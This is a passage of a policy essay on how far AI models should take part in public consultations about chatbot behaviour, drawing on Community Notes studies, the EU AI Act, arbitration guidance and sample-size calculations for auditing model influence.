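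Users can always write a rival note, but on 42% of posts with a note rated helpful, only AI notes have that rating. Miller and colleagues infer that people didn't feel a need to propose an alternative. They may be right, but the AI writer was also first with a lasting note on 60% of the posts where anyone else proposed one, and someone who sees an acceptable note has little reason to write a better one. Ratings measure only whether people accept a note, and people may accept one that differs from what they would have written.

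Community Notes also shows that the middle limit is hard to maintain. In Miller and colleagues' system, one model selects posts that merit a note. Two others write up to three candidate notes each, and another picks the best by predicting what users will find helpful. Further models reject weak candidates, and one deletes published notes whose early ratings look poor. Models therefore select most of what people get to rate, though people still decide which notes appear on X.

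This happened because drafting notes became easier but judging them did not. A note needs roughly ten ratings to get a verdict, and 54% of the undecided notes have fewer. When there are more drafts than people will read, it makes sense to let a model remove the weak ones first. A value-setting process that allowed unlimited drafting would soon face the same choice, so an organiser who wants only people to judge should also cap the number of drafts.

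### What the model does with feedback

Since February 2026, X has also tried a closer form of collaboration. Its model, Grok, drafts a note, users rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May, which covered 10,600 posts.

Feedback made the notes more helpful. The biggest gains came when users challenged the draft's main claim, though De and colleagues base this on only 285 revisions. Even so, the collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by humans alone or by AI alone, and they took longer to get a verdict. De and colleagues think a shortage of raters is an important cause. The collaborative notes also mostly cover posts that had attracted no other notes, and such posts may be harder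 to write about. Posts weren't randomly assigned to the three methods, so the comparison doesn't show that collaboration makes notes worse.

Which suggestions the system accepted matters more for value-setting. It was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. That is sensible when the task is to check facts, but in a consultation about AI, "I don't want a chatbot to do this" may be the most important comment anyone makes. A drafting model that gave such comments as little weight as this system did would fix factual errors in its draft without changing the position the draft takes.

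Fact-checking is also an easier test than value-setting because a user can follow a note's link and see whether the source supports the note. A rule about how a chatbot should treat a lonely teenager has no source to check, so raters will find it harder to notice when a draft has moved away from what people said.

### Who agrees to take part

A model's role can also affect who joins a consultation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. AI did three of the tasks, chosen at random, and humans did the other three.

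People were less interested in joining a discussion when AI did the task instead of a human (by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale), and they expected the discussion to be worse (by 0.29 points). These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially wary of AI summarising contributions, highlighting or mapping arguments, and aggregating opinions, which researchers tend to consider its most promising uses. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking.

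The strict limit rules out several of the uses that people disliked. But none of the 12 tasks in the survey involved writing the text that people would vote on, and respondents judged one task at a time. So the results can't show whether people would be more willing to join if an organiser promised that the model would only facilitate.

The loss of interest was also larger among people who think AI is risky, growing by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of perceived risk. The estimated loss is 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation above the average on that scale and 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below it. This matters more in a consultation about AI than in one about parking, because an organiser who used a model would lose mainly people who worry about AI, and the result would look more favourable to AI than the public is.

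These were reactions to short descriptions, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that people may warm to the tools after using them. In the charity experiments, most participants did prefer having an AI facilitator, but they had already agreed to take part, and people who decline the invitation have no chance to change their minds by using one.

### The three limits side by side

The table combines this evidence with results from the earlier sections.

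| | Facilitation only | Models draft, people judge | Models draft and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality | Modest gain after a reflection chatbot, which could also raise counterarguments (experiment) | More nuanced discussion with model-written statements between rounds (experiment) | No discussion between participants in the Habermas Machine |
| Agreement | No significant change, in groups that mostly agreed already (experiment) | Not measured separately | Up by about 8 points (experiment) |
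| Speed | Limited by how fast people write (argument) | Drafts in seconds, plus time to read and vote (argument) | About 15 minutes per question (experiment) |
| People reached | Many groups at once, but staff must combine the results (argument) | 86% more helpful notes on X in a year (field data) | Thousands, by working in layers (argument); tested with groups of up to five |
| Cost | Saves facilitators, perhaps 15% of the main costs (estimate) | Also saves editing, but needs many raters (argument) | Lowest (argument) |
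| Acceptance | Most participants liked having a facilitator (experiment) | Less interest in joining if AI summarises (survey experiment) | 56% preferred the machine's statement to a human's (experiment); losers can't check the selection (argument) |

The figures in each row come from different people doing different tasks, so they can't simply be subtracted from one another. The machine's eight-point gain might be smaller if people were dividing money between charities, and a facilitator might help in a discussion of political questions.

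### An experiment that would compare the limits

No published study appears to have assigned people from one population to all three limits. The Turku consultation came closest, because it was also an experiment. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a design that independently varied whether groups used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to bring different viewpoints together, giving four conditions.

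The results so far don't separate these conditions. On average, students rated the fairness of the drafting 8.4 out of 10 and the facilitator's impartiality 9.4, according to Kulha and colleagues. But those averages cover all the groups, and AI agents supported only some of them, according to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*. Kulha and colleagues say they will publish findings on the language model's effects later.

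Those findings should help to show what a model adds when a group writes its own recommendations, but the experiment has limits. If the 86 groups were divided evenly, each treatment compares 43 groups with 43 others. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between group averages, roughly twice the effect of the reflection chatbot. The published design also has no condition in which a model chooses between texts.

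A fuller experiment would need four conditions: no model, a model that only facilitates, a model that drafts while humans judge, and a model that both drafts and judges. Researchers would draw groups of five from one sample, assign them to conditions at random, and give them all the same briefing, amount of time and questions about how a chatbot should behave. In each condition with a model, half the groups would use one model and half another, to show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

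The researchers could ask a fresh sample from the same population to vote on the final texts without knowing how each was written, and to say which text best reflected their own view. They would report the answers separately for people in the minority on each question. They shouldn't rely on how satisfied the participants are, since people are poor judges of whether a model has steered them. To measure willingness to join, the researchers could send a separate set of invitations that describe different roles for the model, so that these descriptions don't change who ends up in the main conditions.

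The number of groups needed in each condition, for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, is approximately

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For $d=0.3$, this gives about 175 groups per condition, or 3,500 people in all. At Turku's rate, paying them would cost €280,000, which an AI developer could easily afford.

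If the fresh sample liked the texts from the two drafting conditions equally well, there would be little reason to let models judge. If it clearly preferred the texts that a model had both drafted and chosen, the organiser would need to check the comparison between models. If those texts stayed much the same whichever model produced them, that would be a strong argument for loosening the limit. If they changed with the model, the choice of model would have partly decided the result, even if voters liked it.

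## Writing the restriction and checking that it holds

An organiser has to write the chosen limit so that staff can follow it and outsiders can check it. A label such as "facilitation" is too vague, as the OECD's list showed. A usable rule specifies what goes into the model, what comes out, who sees the output, and what they may do with it. European law already sets limits of this kind for courts.

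### How the EU AI Act separates roles

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, an explanatory note in the Act, extends this category to out-of-court dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It excludes administrative help, such as anonymising documents, and states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

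A system used in one of these areas can still avoid the duties if its role is small enough. Paragraph 3 of *Article 6*, which the European Commission publishes online, lists four grounds for exemption. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions but doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. A provider who claims an exemption must document the reasons before the system goes on the market or into use.

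The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where these lines fall, though they are not binding. Sorting school applications by grade level is a narrow procedural task. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them, is generally not, because it involves a value judgement. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies the same reasoning to courts:

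| What the system does for a court | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Only extracts facts from claims and groups similar ones | Can be exempt as preparatory |
| Proofreads a judgment without changing the content | Exempt |
| Points out factual questions that a finished draft leaves open, without suggesting answers | Exempt |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments from a transcript | May be high-risk |
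| Groups facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision | High-risk |
| Drafts the judgment | High-risk |

Much of this carries over to consultations. Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself lower a system's risk class, so having a person check the output is no substitute for limiting what the system does. The European Commission also assesses connected tools as one system if their joint output influences a decision. Without such a rule, an organiser could produce a model-written draft without giving any single tool the job of drafting: one tool could group comments, another could describe each group in a sentence and a third could order the sentences. Disclaimers don't help either if the provider's other materials promote the use that the disclaimer excludes.

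The Act is a precedent for regulating by role, but not for a ban, because it allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements. A company's consultation about its chatbot is neither a court case nor an election, so these rules probably wouldn't cover it. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply until December 2027.

The Act also regulates translation fairly lightly. Recital 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. A judge who doubts a translation can order another one, but someone in a live discussion usually has to respond to the only version she can read.

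### A rule for arbitrators

Arbitrators, who decide disputes outside the courts, have stricter professional guidance. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) advises them not to delegate to AI tasks such as interpreting facts or applying the law if this could influence a decision. It encourages them to consult the parties before using an AI tool, and they should not use it if the parties disagree about it.

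Ciarb also provides a template order for uses of AI that carry particular risks, including "a non-human influence on the award". Anyone who uses AI in this way must name the tool and identify the passages it drafted. Arbitrators who want to do so must first give notice and allow 14 days for comments. Either party can ask for a hearing, and if the arbitrators then miss the deadline for a written decision, they may not use the tool.

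Guidance for mediators tends to leave more to their judgement. Slaw's *AI in Mediation. The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, rates translation and rewording as moderate risk, and drafting settlement terms and proposing a settlement as high risk. It would still let a mediator use AI proposals as private preparation. In a value-setting process, even that could steer the group, because a facilitator who has just read a model's proposal may ask questions that lead towards it.

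### A sample restriction for 1,000 people

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should behave. They write down their views, discuss them in groups of three, and vote on texts drafted by a panel of 20 participants chosen by lot. The rules below limit the AI mediator to facilitation, except that it may flag comments and sort them under headings that people have written.

| Stage | The model may | The model may not | Who signs off |
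|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and briefing | Translate the finished text | Propose questions, options or arguments | A panel that includes critics and supporters of AI |
| Written contributions | Correct spelling, translate, ask questions from a published list | Complete sentences, suggest reasons or reword | The participant; bilingual readers check a sample |
| Screening | Flag exact duplicates and possible abuse | Hide, merge or delete anything | Two human moderators |
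| Group discussion | Manage turns and time, translate, transcribe | Recap, repeat a figure, suggest an option or raise a missing argument | Each group, which writes its own main points |
| Sorting | Put comments under headings that people wrote | Create or rank headings, or write summaries | Two analysts, who read everything marked "other" |
| Drafting | Correct spelling | Write, reword, shorten or reorder sentences | The drafting panel |
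| Choosing | Nothing | Score, rank, shortlist or predict votes | All participants, by vote |
| Preparing the text for training | Nothing | Reword, split or merge principles | The drafting panel, before training starts |

The model may do only what the table lists. The rule doesn't cover ordinary software that anyone can rerun, such as a timer or a vote counter. Before the consultation opens, the organiser publishes the model's name, version and instructions. A log then records every input and output, the time, and the person who approved it. An independent auditor sees the full log, but the public sees a version without personal details because the log will contain private remarks.

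The last stage of a process is easy to leave out of the restriction. In the 2023 consultation for Anthropic's chatbot, the researchers rewrote the principles as training instructions after the public had voted. If a model did that rewriting, it could change every rule without breaking a restriction that ended with the vote.

These rules leave people with a manageable amount of work. If each participant writes two comments, the drafting panel has 2,000 to read. At a minute per comment, 20 people could divide them up and have each one read twice in under three and a half hours. Writing a good text from them will take much longer, but it is a normal task for a citizens' assembly.

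### How a restriction leaks

Using a permitted output for a different purpose can break the restriction. Suppose an organiser lets staff use model-written summaries to navigate the comments, and a week later the phrase "age-appropriate safeguards" appears in the panel's draft. The organiser can search the log for distinctive phrases and check where each first appeared. If the phrase is in the summary but in no earlier comment, wording from the summary has probably entered the draft.

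Showing participants the summary early doesn't necessarily prevent this. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that transcribes small-group conversations and can produce an analysis while everyone is still in the room. Participants can then challenge the analysis, which should make it more accurate, but they also see the model's wording shortly before they write their own.

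Parisi and colleagues suspect that a moderator's recaps of figures moved money between charities. If the rules forbid such recaps, they are easier to catch, because an auditor can search the moderator's messages for figures and options, and any match is a breach, whatever its tone. If the rules allow recaps, the log is less useful. Groups may well settle on figures that the model repeated, but the model may have repeated them because they were already popular.

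Editing a rule's language can change how much it commits the developer to do. Suppose the panel writes, "A chatbot must tell a parent if a child talks about self-harm." An edited version reads, "Chatbots should inform parents about self-harm where appropriate." The edit sounds more professional, but "should" and "where appropriate" let the developer decide when to do nothing. Software can compare the two versions and flag every change to words like "must", "should", "never", "only" and "unless". The European Commission applies a similar test when it exempts systems that improve finished work. The system's changes shouldn't alter anyone's rights, protection, or legal or economic position.

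Private use by staff is much harder to detect. A hurried editor may ask a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph and paste in the answer. The document's history will show a finished paragraph appearing all at once, but a paragraph pasted from the editor's own notes would look the same, and one retyped from a phone would look like ordinary writing. Software for detecting AI-written text can lead to false accusations. It is more useful to have staff sign a statement of which passages a model helped to write, as in Ciarb's template, and to ask them which comments each passage is based on. Staff will be more honest if the only consequence of admitting a model's help is that the passage goes back to the panel.

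Participants may also use chatbots at home. Ciarb tells arbitrators not to regulate the parties' private use of AI as long as it doesn't interfere with the proceedings and the local courts generally allow it. A similar approach makes sense here, because an organiser can't enforce a ban and some people need help with writing. But this permitted use can still shift the group's overall position. If 300 of the 1,000 participants consult the same chatbot and each moves 5 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, the overall average moves by 1.5 points.

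Unusually similar wording across contributions would suggest that people used chatbots to write them. The organiser can also ask people afterwards whether they used one, with no penalty for saying yes. Comparing users with non-users gives only a rough estimate of the effect of chatbot use, because people who use chatbots probably like AI more to begin with. A better precaution is to collect a rating and a one-sentence answer in a live session before anyone writes a longer contribution.

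### Tracing each sentence to a person

The organiser can check the drafting rule by recording, for every sentence of the final text, who first wrote it, which comments it draws on, every later change, and who approved each change. For example, participant 412 writes, "A chatbot must admit it is a machine if you seriously ask." The panel changes "you" to "a user" and "seriously" to "sincerely", and two named members approve the edits. A text of 60 sentences is short enough for an auditor to check in full.

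Because these records link every sentence to its sources, ordinary software can also list all the comments that no sentence draws on. The panel can read that list before it finishes, without a model deciding which omissions deserve attention.

If a sentence has no human author, it goes back to the panel. If the auditor discovers this after the vote, participants should vote on the sentence again, even if it seems harmless. The records can't show where an idea came from, so if a panel member writes every word of a sentence herself after a long conversation with a chatbot, they will still list her as the author.

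### An arm without a model

The log can show rule-breaking, but not whether the permitted uses steer people. To test that, the organiser can randomly assign groups to discuss with or without the model, giving them all the same briefing and the same amount of time. The groups without it could use a plain timer and human interpreters. Because interpreters can steer people too, a difference between the two sets of groups would show that the choice of method matters, but not which method is right.

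Suppose each group ends by rating proposed rules from 0 to 100, where a higher score always means more freedom for AI. The group's result is its average score across the rules. Choosing this single measure in advance avoids the chance findings that can come from testing many rules separately. It also measures shifts toward more or less freedom for AI, which matter most for circularity.

The organiser wants to detect a shift of $\delta=5$ points, slightly less than the largest one in the charity experiments. If group results have a standard deviation of $\sigma=20$ points, the earlier sample-size formula, with $d=\delta/\sigma$, gives the number of groups needed in each arm:

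$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=2\times7.84\times16\approx251$$

As before, this assumes a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. With groups of three, each arm needs 753 people, or 1,506 in total. The calculation uses the group as its unit because members of a group influence one another.

The 20-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. A standard deviation of 10 points would require only 63 groups per arm, while one of 30 points would require 565. A pilot should therefore measure the standard deviation first.

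If groups' final results have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 1,000-person process is too small to reliably detect a 5-point shift. With 166 groups of three in each arm, the smallest shift it could reliably detect is about 6.1 points. The organiser can improve on that by having everyone rate the rules privately before the discussion. If a group's opening average has a correlation of 0.7 with its final result, adjusting for the opening average leaves $1-0.7^2$, or 51%, of the variance. The test then needs 128 groups in each arm, or 768 people in total.

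### The model-swap test

A model-swap test runs the same step with different models to see how much the result depends on the model. For translating or sorting, organisers can reuse saved inputs, so they need no extra participants. They should first run the same model twice, because its output may vary between runs. If two runs of one model put 60 of 2,000 comments under different headings, but two different models disagree on 200, the choice of model clearly matters. People can then read those 200 comments to see whether one model keeps putting criticism of AI under "other".

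Rerunning also needs a much smaller sample, because each input serves as its own comparison. If the differences between two models' outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting an average difference of 5 takes

$$n=\frac{7.84\times10^2}{5^2}\approx32$$

saved inputs. The columnist in Slaw recommends varying the instructions and comparing the outputs as well. That is a useful addition, since a small change in an instruction could matter as much as a change of model.

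Saved transcripts work less well for testing a live moderator. Once a second model asks a different question, the participants' recorded replies no longer answer it, so the comparison is valid only up to that point. A proper test needs live groups with each model. Three arms (no model, model A and model B) would need 384 groups, or 1,152 people, even after adjusting for opening views. If the 1,000-person process divided its 333 groups equally among the arms, it could detect a shift of about 5.4 points in any one comparison, which is close enough to make the test worth running.

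The arm without a model is still necessary, because swapping models won't reveal a leaning that they share.

### What smaller processes can do

A 36-person assembly has 12 groups of three. A comparison with six groups in each arm could reliably detect only shifts of about 32 points or more, which people would probably notice without statistics. For a process this small, it is often simplest to use human facilitators and no model.

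*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how Demos, a British think tank, consulted residents of Camden, London, about adult social care. More than 1,200 people answered an opening question, and 41 of them then discussed the subject online. A trained facilitator led part of the discussion. Participants mostly ran the rest themselves, with software prompting people who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% said they had opportunities to share their ideas in the sessions that included these self-run discussions, although quieter participants still left plenty of silences.

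Using both methods in the same sessions is a good idea for a small process, because each group can be compared with itself. The organiser should record what groups decide under each method, and rotate which questions get which method so that a difference between two questions isn't mistaken for an effect of the software.

Organisers of small processes can also test a model with artificial comments. An organiser could write 100 pairs of comments matched in length and style, with one comment in each pair asking for tighter limits on chatbots and the other for looser ones. The model then screens all 200. Suppose that in 40 pairs it flags one comment but not the other, and in 30 of those the flagged comment asks for tighter limits. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The organiser can use these counts to answer Reber's question about whether a moderating AI is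 more severe on certain ideas. Reber distinguishes bias against ideas from bias against groups of people and languages, so the organiser should also write pairs that express the same view in fluent and in halting English.

Several organisers could also combine their results. Ten consultations of 150 people each would provide 500 groups of three, almost enough for the two-arm test without any adjustment. The organisers would have to use the same model, instructions and rating scale, and each would have to assign its own groups at random.

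### When to relax the restriction, and who decides

An organiser may later want to let the model do more, such as write recaps. The case for this should start with a benefit to participants or the final text, because saving staff time isn't enough. The organiser should also answer the three questions that apply to every role: how far the model could move the result, whether people would notice, and whether they could undo the effect before the vote.

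The test results then need to show that any steering is small, which a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't do. With 251 groups per arm, an observed difference of 2 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to 5.5, so a 5-point shift is still possible even though the difference isn't significant. A better rule is to relax the restriction only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, which in this example means an observed difference of no more than about 1.5 points. The organiser should also check the results for people who are wary of AI, because the average shift can be small even when theirs is larger.

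Permission should cover one operation and one version of the model. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells British family mediators to check that a tool is still appropriate whenever its maker updates it. Whoever runs a consultation should repeat at least the tests on saved inputs and artificial comments after each update.

The developer shouldn't make the decision, because it benefits if the rules favour its products. The organiser's staff shouldn't either, because they would be deciding whether to reduce their own workload. Participants have the best claim to decide, but Ciarb's rule that arbitrators refrain if the parties disagree would let one person in 1,000 block any change. A panel of participants chosen by lot could decide instead, with advice from an auditor whom the developer can't dismiss. The panel could require a two-thirds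 majority overall and a simple majority among members who said at the outset that they were wary of AI.

The panel should decide before anyone has seen the contributions, because after that people may choose a tool for the result they expect from it. Ciarb's template is a good model for the procedure: written notice, time for objections, a reasoned decision, and no permission if the deadline passes. Tightening the restriction can be much quicker. If the log shows a moderator suggesting options, the organiser should be able to switch it off during the session and explain afterwards.
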